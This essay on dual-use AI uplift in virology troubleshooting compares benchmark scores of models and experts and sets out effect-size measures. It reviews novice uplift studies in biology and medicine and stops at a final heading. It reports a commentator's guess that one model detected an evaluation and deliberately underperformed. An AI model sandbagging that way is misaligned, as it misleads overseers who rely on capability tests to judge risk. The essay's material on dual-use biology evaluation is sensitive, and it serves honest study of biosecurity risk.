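# Do AI models that beat experts at troubleshooting help experts or novices more?

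## What troubleshooting tests measure and what "uplift" means

Troubleshooting is working out why a laboratory experiment failed and what to change before the next attempt. Since 2025, large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have outscored specialist biologists on written tests of this skill, which raises the question of who would benefit from them. People with laboratory training can describe a fault precisely, tell good advice from bad and act on it, but they already know some of the answers. Beginners know almost none of the answers, but it is much less clear whether they can describe the fault, judge the advice and act on it.

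The question became pressing in April 2025, when SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test. Virology is "dual-use" because the skills needed to make a vaccine can also help someone cause an outbreak. A model that mainly helps beginners would let more people misuse a virus, while one that mainly helps trained people would make a much smaller group more capable. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described both dangers: people with minimal expertise recreating known threats, and highly skilled actors building weapons. It also said that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

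### The terms

Uplift is the improvement in a person's results when they can use an AI model in addition to the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Researchers measure it against a comparison group that may search the web but may not use AI, here called the internet-only group. To keep AI out of that group's searches, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had participants use Google's plain "Web" tab, because the ordinary results page opens with an AI summary.

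Differential uplift is the uplift of trained people minus the uplift of novices. If a model raises trained people's success rate by 10 percentage points and novices' by 4, the differential uplift is 6 points.

A novice has little or no hands-on experience of the task. Studies set different thresholds for this, and novices' backgrounds vary considerably. Zhang and colleagues counted both philosophy graduates and Python programmers with science degrees as novices if they had hardly ever run a complex biological experiment. A trained person is anyone with relevant practical training, from a graduate student upwards, and an "expert" is a specialist at doctoral level or above. SecureBio uses "expert" more loosely, requiring only one year of graduate research from the people who wrote its test, although they averaged nearly six.

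Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put in writing, such as how to judge by eye whether a cell culture is healthy. Biologists pick up much of it from colleagues. A novice with a good library still lacks it, and for a long time that seemed to be a natural limit on misuse.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test meant to measure this kind of knowledge. For the test, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question presents an experimental scenario and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other virologists reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with a photograph or other image.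 They cover virology methods with dual-use potential. SecureBio left out general cell and molecular biology and a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

In the usual format, four to ten statements follow the scenario, and a candidate earns credit only by marking every true statement and no false one. With six statements, a random guess has a 1 in 64 chance of being right. The rule also magnifies differences in ability. If the judgements are independent, someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time. At 87% per statement, the figure is about 43%. Real statements vary in difficulty and judgements about them are correlated, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a fairly modest difference in accuracy on individual statements can double a score.

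For comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions that matched their declared specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the full test and beat 94% of the virologists on their own question sets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and beat 81%. SecureBio also tested older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already beat the median virologist.

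Two features of this comparison make the experts look weaker than they would be at work. First, they could not consult colleagues. SecureBio's own account describes doctoral researchers regularly showing pictures and notebooks to people down the corridor, so virologists don't usually solve laboratory problems alone with a search engine. Second, the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio takes the result to mean that individual experts are surprisingly poor at identifying their field's consensus, and that models are good at it because they have absorbed scraps of advice from papers, forums and patents. That explanation is plausible, and it implies that the test covers only the parts of tacit knowledge that someone has written down.

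Scores have risen since, though not steeply. TakeOverBench, a public tracker of dangerous capabilities, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in *Biological weapons development*. In April 2026, SecureBio measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, above every expert who had taken the test and a level only Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached before. GPT-5.6 Sol scored roughly 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 55.8% from OpenAI's own run and 57.8% from SecureBio's, the highest score SecureBio had seen. SecureBio excludes questions that a model refuses to answer, which probably explains part of the gap between the two scores.

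GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, may not have improved on earlier models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that its results on OpenAI's tests at this level "regressed slightly" and that SecureBio found both gains and losses. He guesses that the model detected the evaluation and deliberately underperformed.

Some published scores also come from other versions of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 text questions from a 279-question edition, on which experts scored 21.1%. Scores on that subset are not directly comparable with the figures above.

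### Other tests give other answers

The virology test has lasted unusually well. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this area, and named it as an exception. It is still only one test, and models do not beat experts on all of them. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on four:

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
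|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Mark every true statement about a virology problem | 31% (80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Write a short answer that repairs a published protocol | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit-knowledge set | Answer a multiple-choice question with four options | 80% (most common expert answer) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Write a short answer that repairs an unpublished protocol | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

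ProtocolQA is the only test on which the model falls short however OpenAI counts refusals. The research organisation FutureHouse built the original as a multiple-choice test. It planted serious errors in common published protocols, described the bad result and asked for the fix. OpenAI took 108 of the questions and removed the options, so a model has to produce the answer itself. This makes a large difference to scores. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reported that o3 scored 78% on the multiple-choice version, against an expert average of 79%. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, scored 43.8% on the open version, and the newer Astra did no better.

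The 54% in the table is the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile of the 19 OpenAI tested, so Astra could score lower and still match a typical scientist in the group.

For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online, then introduced three realistic mistakes into each. Astra's scores on the two written-answer tests are only seven points apart, although private protocols might be expected to be harder for a model than published ones. The human score to beat differs more, at 54% on the other test and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. Whether a model "beats experts" therefore depends a good deal on how well a small group of experts happened to do, and TroubleshootingBench used only 12. OpenAI thinks this test and the tacit-knowledge set may be near the end of their usefulness and is considering retiring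 both.

Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. The tacit-knowledge set consists of 60 unpublished questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and they are close enough to weapons work that Astra refused 29.2% of them. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for approved laboratories with the same underlying weights as Astra and a looser refusal policy. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, compared with Astra's 63.3%. The 15-point difference came from refusing fewer questions. OpenAI's adjusted scores try to correct for refusals by counting each one as a correct answer, so they are an upper bound.

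Labwork Bench, a newer test that appears in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), is closer to ordinary laboratory help. It asks models to link changes in real protocols to their experimental outcomes, and it covers optimising protocols as well as repairing them. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, but these scores don't show how either model compares with a biologist.

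### Two inferences from one score

In the week the virology test came out, AI Frontiers warned that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors." It treats the danger as a product of how many people have the skills, how many of those intend harm, and how severe the harm could be. A few hundred virologists from top programmes have the skills today. If a chatbot gives those skills to hundreds of millions of people, the probability of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude, even if malicious intent stays rare. AI Frontiers acknowledged that no public model could build and release a virus for a user with no expertise, but argued that the risk grows well before models reach that point.

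The "if" is the weak step, because access to a model that can answer virology questions does not by itself give someone a virologist's skills, and the multiplication works only if it comes close to doing so. SecureBio addressed this objection, granting that "to some degree" a person needs expertise to ask such detailed questions. It replied that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can take a learner to the point where they get stuck, and that the test covers the problems on which people are most likely to fail without an experienced guide. Its example of someone who would benefit was a first-year graduate student or an undergraduate with a failed experiment and a picture of it. This is believable, but such a student already has a laboratory, a supervisor and some practice.

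OpenAI acts on a cautious version of the same inference. It assumes that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to recreate a known threat, so it treats high scores on these tests as a warning that a model might help novices. In its 2025 safety document *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but it applied its stricter biological safeguards anyway.

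The opposite inference starts from the fact that a virologist has already chosen which details of the failure to mention in a test question and, in the virology test, has supplied a short list of possible answers. A person at the bench has neither, and must notice the relevant details, put them into words, decide whether the reply makes sense and then carry it out. On this view, a better model mostly helps people who can do these things, and novices' greater ignorance stops them from using it.

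SecureBio's later assessments give this view some support. Its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 and found that it tended to give high-level direction and withhold practical detail, which they thought would probably limit uplift for novices but might still help experienced actors. They reported "meaningful expert uplift" from GPT-5.6 Sol on dual-use tasks, but said that human input remained necessary because the model's judgement was limited. Both assessments are specialists' impressions, with no comparison group. The GPT-5.5 finding also depends on the model withholding detail, so it might not hold for a model without safeguards. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part whether a model this good would speed up their research, almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using one.

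Nobody can settle this from a model's score, because no user appears in the test. Suppose that a model gives the right answer to 58% of well-posed questions, that a virologist working alone would solve 22% of the problems and that a novice would solve 2%. If both could pass the problem to the model and carry out its answer perfectly, both would end at 58%, and the novice would have gained 56 points to the virologist's 36. Now suppose that the virologist manages the passing and the carrying out nine times in ten, and the novice only one time in five. The virologist ends at about 52% and the novice at about 12%, for gains of roughly 30 points and 10. The model's score is the same in both cases and the order of the gains has reversed. (The success rates are invented.)

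The score is also not a reliable upper or lower limit on what a person can do with the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that most tests record a single reply to a single prompt. A user can talk to several models for hours, learning and refining a plan, and could do better than the recorded score, or could do worse by asking poor questions or following the wrong advice. To find out which happens, researchers need to test people at more than one level of training, with and without the model. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for novices on the virology test, and another team has run a trial with novices in a working laboratory.

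## How the answer depends on what is counted

Even if we knew exactly how often novices and trained people succeed with and without AI, we would have to choose how to measure a gain before we could say who gains more. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, gives an example in which a treatment raises one group's average result from 5 to 10 and another's from 15 to 20. Both groups gain 5, so the treatment helps them equally if we subtract. If we divide instead, the first group gains more, because its result doubles while the second group's rises by a third.

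Any two groups that start at different levels and gain the same amount will have different ratios. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) state in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that if the treatment and the group characteristic both affect the outcome, the treatment's effect will differ between the groups when measured by subtraction, by division, or by both. Training and AI probably both affect whether a repair succeeds. If so, AI can help novices and trained people equally by one of these measures, but not by both.

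### Five measures of a gain

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. If AI raises a group's success rate from 20% to 35%, the gain is 15 points, so giving 100 people access will produce about 15 more successes. Bulbulia recommends this scale for most policy questions because it relates directly to outcomes.

The risk ratio divides one rate by the other, which gives 1.75 for the same change. ("Risk" is a term from medicine and here just means the probability of success.) Ratios make changes from a low base look large. For example, a rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate, even though 97 in 100 attempts still fail.

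The odds ratio is easier to misread. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a success rate of 70% means odds of about 2.3, and 85% means odds of about 5.7. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* uses a hypothetical drug trial with these two survival rates. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients on the drug are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. The two ratios are close when success rates are below about 10%, and differ more as success becomes more common.

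Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without it, but the confidence interval beside that number is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the success rates here because both rates are low. The difference could be much larger for trained people, whose success rates are higher. If AI doubled everyone's success rate, from 5% to 10% for novices and from 40% to 80% for trained people, the odds ratios would be 2.1 and 6.0. A reader who mistook these for risk ratios would think that AI had helped trained people nearly three times as much. *Distributional interaction* describes the same problem in epidemiology.

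Time saved matters most when people would eventually succeed anyway. A team that is certain to finish cannot raise its success rate, but it might finish months sooner. In a laboratory trial with 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that the group with AI succeeded at one task about six days earlier. Who benefits more can also depend on whether the saving is counted in days or as a share of the original time. If AI cuts a novice's repair from 20 days to 15 and a trained person's from 4 days to 2, the novice saves more days but the trained person saves a larger share. Researchers also have to decide how to count people who never finish.

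The last option is to count only changes that reach a fixed threshold. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in a study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 participants write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with AI and some with only the internet, and specialists scored the plans. A gain counted as "material" if it was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scoring range. Only the radiological plans showed a material gain.

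For most of these plans, Gupta and colleagues recruited people with a little relevant coursework and excluded everyone above or below that level. They argue that complete beginners could not act on the guidance, and that people with more training could already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect. The second argument is weak, because comparing them with equally trained people without AI would account for the skill they already had. A better reason Gupta and colleagues give is that company safety policies are mostly about whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. But choosing that measure means that a trained person who was already dangerous never counts as helped, however much they improve.

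If AI helps one group and harms the other, or if novices start behind trained people and finish ahead of them, the effects on the two groups will differ however the scale is stretched or squeezed. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, discuss such cases as "crossover" interactions. In all other cases, some rescaling will always remove the difference, as *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains. Trained people will often start ahead and stay ahead at the bench, so the choice of scale will often determine which group appears to benefit more.

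AI researchers have not agreed on what "uplift" means or how to measure it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model to the next. Reporting all four success rates, for experts and novices with and without AI, would solve much of the problem because readers could then calculate whichever comparison they wanted. Knol and VanderWeele complained in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (2012) that medical researchers often fail to do this.

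### One repair in four stages

In a repair with AI, the user describes the fault and the model diagnoses it. The user must then accept the advice if it is right, or reject it if it is wrong, and finally carry out the fix. The probability that AI leads to a successful repair is the product of four probabilities:

D × M × A × C

D is the probability that the user describes the fault well enough, M that the model correctly diagnoses a well-described fault, A that the user accepts correct advice, and C that the user carries out the right fix.

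Users can also fall back on their own diagnosis. Let S be the probability that they would find the fault without AI, and R the probability that they reject wrong advice. Without AI they succeed with probability S × C. With AI, their gain is:

C × [D × M × A × (1 − S) − (1 − D × M) × (1 − R) × S]

The first part inside the brackets is correct advice on faults that the user would have missed. The second is wrong advice that leads the user astray on faults they would have solved. Here are some invented values:

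| Probability that | Novice | Trained person |
|---|---|---|
| the user describes the fault well enough (D) | 50% | 90% |
| the model diagnoses a well-described fault (M) | 70% | 70% |
| the user accepts correct advice (A) | 80% | 90% |
| the user rejects wrong advice (R) | 30% | 80% |
| the user carries out the right fix (C) | 30% | 90% |
| the user finds the fault without AI (S) | 5% | 40% |

The novice goes from 1.5% to 8.8%, and the trained person goes from 36% to 64%. The trained person gains more in percentage points (28 against 7), but the novice has the larger risk ratio (5.9 against 1.8).

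If a better model raised M by 10 points, the novice would gain another 1.2 points and the trained person another 5.0. With these values, every improvement in a model's diagnosis widens the gap in points. The novice would benefit more from help at the bench. If a skilled technician carried out the fix, raising C to 90% with or without AI, the novice's gain from AI would triple to 22 points.

AI can also do harm. A specialist who would find 80% of faults alone might consult a model that is right 60% of the time, accept 90% of its correct advice and reject only 60% of its wrong advice. That specialist would succeed about two percentage points less often than without the model, even if they made no mistakes in the hands-on work.

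In this simplified model of troubleshooting, there is only one attempt, a badly described fault always gets wrong advice, and the faults the AI can't solve are unrelated to those the user can't solve. The last assumption is probably false, because hard faults are likely to be hard for both. Dropping it would reduce the trained person's gain more than the novice's, because being able to catch the AI's mistakes helps less on problems the user can't solve either.

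### When AI replaces skill and when it multiplies it

In this formula, people who are good at diagnosing problems gain less from being given a diagnosis, while people who are good at bench work gain more. Trained people tend to be better at both, so whether they gain more than novices depends on which skill matters more for the task.

If everyone could pass the fault to the model and carry out its answer perfectly, differences in their own skill would no longer affect the result. Each person would gain M minus S. Using the values in the table, that is 65 points for the novice and 30 for the trained person.

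If the fault is so obscure that neither person could find it alone, S is zero for both and the gain is D × M × A × C. That is about 8 points for the novice and 51 for the trained person, who gains more because they bring more skill to using the AI.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, reach a similar conclusion about physicians. In their model, AI makes up for a physician's weakness in diagnosis, but a diagnosis has value only if the physician can identify a treatment. A physician who can rarely identify one gains little, however accurate the AI becomes. In a more general version, inequality between workers first falls as a tool improves, because the tool replaces skill at carrying out tasks. It later rises, because people who are good at spotting opportunities for improvement benefit more from the tool. They also found that relative inequality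 can fall while absolute inequality grows, so the answer again depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the two cases as ends of a range. AI narrows relative differences between workers when it can replace their skill and widens them when it is useful only together with skill. In between, it multiplies everyone's output by the same factor, which leaves relative differences unchanged but gives better workers a larger absolute gain. The paper places generative AI mostly at the replacing end, based on evidence from tasks such as writing. It suggests that AI may instead widen differences in analytical tasks. I would be wary of applying the writing result to laboratory work, where a chatbot can draft the instructions but the worker still has to do the pipetting.

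### Several steps in a row

Most laboratory procedures have several steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of getting each step right from 40% to 60%, and a trained person's from 80% to 92%. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting five steps right is the single-step chance raised to the fifth power.

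| | Novice, one step | Trained person, one step | Novice, five steps | Trained person, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 40% | 80% | 1.0% | 32.8% |
| Success with AI | 60% | 92% | 7.8% | 65.9% |
| Gain in points | 20 | 12 | 7 | 33 |
| Risk ratio | 1.5 | 1.15 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | 2.3 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 4.0 |

The novice gains more points on a single step. With the same people and the same AI, the trained person gains slightly more over two steps (20.6 points against 20.0) and nearly five times as many over five. The novice has the larger risk ratio throughout, because the risk ratio for the whole task is the product of the ratios for each step. The odds ratio is larger for the trained person at first, but becomes larger for the novice as steps are added.

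The trained person gains so many points because an improvement at one step helps only if the other steps also succeed. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that when the qualities of tasks multiply in this way, automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) identifies conditions under which a change in ability produces a sharp jump in the chance of completing a job.

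The table's figures are based on AI helping equally at every step, which overstates the help from a tool that mainly diagnoses faults. If AI helped at only one of the five steps, the novice's chance of success would rise from 1.0% to 1.5% and the trained person's from 32.8% to 37.7%.

The answer changes again when people can make repeated attempts. If both people get ten independent tries at the five-step procedure, AI raises the novice's chance of succeeding at least once from about 10% to about 56%, and the trained person's from 98% to almost 100%. The novice gains 46 points and the trained person 2. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who misunderstands a step will probably repeat the mistake, and each attempt uses up time and materials. Still, a study that allows one attempt and a study that allows many could reach opposite conclusions about the same people.

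Where to set a pass mark is another arbitrary choice. If "capable" means succeeding on at least half of attempts, AI makes the trained person capable, while the novice still falls far short. If it means succeeding on at least 5%, AI makes the novice capable, while the trained person gains nothing by this measure because they already passed without AI.

*Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, a review in developmental psychology, offers a sensible way to choose between subtraction and division, recommending differences in rates for public health questions and multiplication for explaining a mechanism that works in sequential stages. For repairs, ratios help explain how the steps combine, and percentage points show how many more repairs will succeed.

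### Floors and ceilings

A test that is too easy or too hard can also hide a gain. If trained people already score 95% without AI, they can't gain more than 5 points, so novices will almost certainly appear to benefit more (a ceiling effect). If the test is so hard that novices fail with or without AI, only trained people will appear to benefit (a floor effect).

The same improvement in ability can raise people's success rates by different amounts, depending on where they start. If AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by 2.7, someone who starts at 50% rises to 73%, but someone who starts at 2% reaches only 5%, and someone who starts at 98% reaches 99%. *Discourse on measurement* makes the same point about memory, where equal changes in a memory's strength can produce unequal changes in the probability of recalling it.

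Psychologists have had this problem in studies of the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. Some experiments found that a harder first target changed the size of the effect, and others did not. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* compared them and found that scores had converged near 100% in every experiment that found a difference, so the ceiling had probably created the difference.

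Floors and ceilings can also make a null result look more certain than it is. In simulations, *Robustness of statistical methods* found that as scores pile up at either end of the scale, the measured difference between two groups shrinks towards zero and its confidence interval narrows.

Hong and colleagues planned their novice trial assuming that 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence of tasks, but only 5 of 76 people and 4 of 77 did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. When Hong and colleagues looked at partial progress, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps.

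When scores are near zero, a fixed cut-off can make a gain even harder to detect, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Technical specialists gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of successfully releasing the agent. A 10-point gain on that item was therefore impossible, even if the plans written without AI had scored zero. Other items, such as accuracy, left more room for a gain, so the biological result does not depend on the release item alone.

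The Virology Capabilities Test marks each answer as either right or wrong, which can also push novices' scores towards the bottom of the scale. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by also counting how many of a participant's choices would have to change to make the answer correct. Such partial credit can reveal learning that a pass mark misses, but a novice who gets four steps out of five right may still end up with a failed experiment. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend deriving the measure from an explicit account of the risk. If the concern is whether someone can finish a procedure, completed procedures should be the main result. Partial progress is more useful for judging whether novices might finish with more time or a better model.

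## Describing the fault and judging the answer

In a test question, an expert has already described the fault. At the bench, a novice may have noticed only that some cells look wrong, and the cause could be the cells, a reagent or a mistake made three days earlier. A model's score therefore measures M in the formula above, but not D (describing the fault) or A (accepting correct advice).

Medical researchers have studied these two stages more closely than biologists have. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) call the distance between a patient's vague complaint and a clearly stated clinical problem the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history, and much of the diagnosis happens in the process. In a 1975 study the paper cites, doctors could reach the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and history for 66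 of 80 new outpatients.

Hua and colleagues tested how current models handle this stage, using four cases that open with a short message from a patient. In one, the patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. They also have diabetes and have skipped their insulin, which could make this an emergency, but this comes out only later. In July 2026 the researchers ran each case once on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 runs, the model's first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medication.

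The models responded more cautiously to a patient whose first message was "chest hurt", because that sounds alarming. Their caution depended on how the patient presented the problem, which puts patients who can't tell which details are alarming at a disadvantage. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in biology. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report, they tested whether seven models could choose the right software for a biological design task. When the question stated what the software had to do, many of the models scored around 80%. When the models had to work that out from a scenario, all seven did worse, and refusals did not explain the drop. Specialists wrote the scenarios, so a novice's own account of a problem would probably be even harder for the models to work from.

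### Novices with AI on written questions

Zhang and colleagues' study is the best evidence on what novices can do once someone else has described the problem. The study had 57 novices in two groups. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long computing task, with or without AI.

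The eight sets of tasks had time limits ranging from an hour and a half for a virology question to 13 hours for the longest task. People in the AI condition could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4, and could compare the models' answers.

Accuracy rose overall from about 5% to just over 17%, but results differed widely between tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about working with human pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with AI, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts still scored higher on a test of general molecular biology techniques, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score.

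These comparisons with experts are weaker than they look. The virology result comes from the ten non-scientists, who answered a sample of 60 questions and had up to 90 minutes for each, whereas experts had 15 to 30. The extra time probably mattered, because on most task sets the scores of novices with AI rose as they worked, while the scores of those without it hardly changed. At least one participant was also not a complete beginner, and wrote about drawing on past "wet lab" (hands-on biological) work.

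The bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues never gave the experts AI, so their study can't show whether experts or novices gain more. Novices gained 22.6 points on the virology test, and experts would have had to reach 44.8% with AI to gain as much. On the full test, o3 alone scored 43.8%. An expert who simply copied o3's answers would therefore have gained about as much as the novices did, and one who corrected a few of its mistakes would have gained more. The medical trials described below give reasons to doubt that experts would do either.

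Novices often did worse than the models they were using. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3% and a model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the figures were 42.2% and 60.5%. Part of this gap may come from comparing novices with the best-scoring model, which they could not have identified in advance. Zhang and colleagues give the average for all the models on the human pathogens test, and novices with AI matched it almost exactly.

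Novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, scoring 27.8% to the best model's 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found some of the questions posted online in full, so I would not put much weight on this result.

AI made no clear difference on one task set, a long virology problem. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Both groups had received the key research paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helped less because participants had to read the paper rather than search for information. For the same reason, a model may help less when someone already has the right document or has a colleague who can point to it.

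### Does a novice need good judgement?

People who expect novices to gain little usually argue that novices can't tell good advice from bad. Zhang and colleagues' participants were indeed poor at this. When novices with AI said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without AI. But about 83% of the participants who used AI described verifying something a model had told them, and 52% were unsure which model to believe. One virology participant found that Claude and Gemini disagreed about whether water was suitable for a step and went to other sources to settle it.

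But Zhang and colleagues also report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. They give no figure for this, and those novices may also have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that deferring helps. The result makes sense, though, because someone who would almost never find the answer alone has little to lose by trusting a model that is often right.

On a written test, the fault is already well described and there is no bench work, so D and C are both 100%. With the invented values from the previous section, the novice, who accepts 80% of correct advice and rejects 30% of wrong advice, would score about 57%. If they accepted all the advice, they would score 70%, the same as the model. The trained person would score about 75% by using their own judgement and 70% by accepting everything.

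Poor judgement is less of an obstacle for novices than people often assume, at least on written questions. Good judgement helps trained people more, because they have correct ideas that they might otherwise abandon for a model's wrong answer. However, deferring to a model is riskier at the bench than on a test, because a wrong fix can use up a week and the last of a sample.

Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, wrote in its summary that AI can in some cases approximate years of biology study in hours. That fairly describes some of the test scores, but the questions themselves also helped participants. One internet-only participant said they concentrated on the answer options because eliminating wrong ones was much easier than working from the scenario.

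### When users have to describe the problem

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, removed much of this help. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about common illnesses and asked them which conditions might be the cause and what kind of care to seek. Three groups consulted an AI model, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. They counted an answer as correct if it included at least one condition from a list written by doctors.

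| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when it received the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's suggestions in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

In the table, the models suggested a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, and in about 69% when they relied on what a participant told them. Participants then included a relevant condition in their own answers at most about half as often as the models had suggested one. In the formula, D was very roughly 70% and A was at most about 50%.

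Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

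Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those conditions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying that the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

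The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people who used their normal sources as for people who used AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what kind of care to seek.

AI helped Zhang and colleagues' novices a lot but didn't help Bean and colleagues' participants at all. One likely reason is that the novices could give the model a complete technical question, while the participants in the other study had to decide what to say. But the studies differ in other ways. Bean and colleagues ran their trial in autumn 2024 with older models, and paid participants £2.25 for what was probably a fairly quick task. There was also less room for AI to help because the illnesses were common ones, which people may recognise or look up easily, whereas few people could do the same with a failed virology experiment.

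Even this trial made describing the problem easier than it would be in practice. Participants received the symptoms written in plain language and only had to choose which ones to pass on, whereas a novice with a failed experiment has to notice the symptoms first.

Developers sometimes have an AI model play the user, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. The simulations also failed to predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A simulated novice in a laboratory could be misleading in the same way, because a model told to act ignorant may still mention the right details.

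### Can the model ask the questions?

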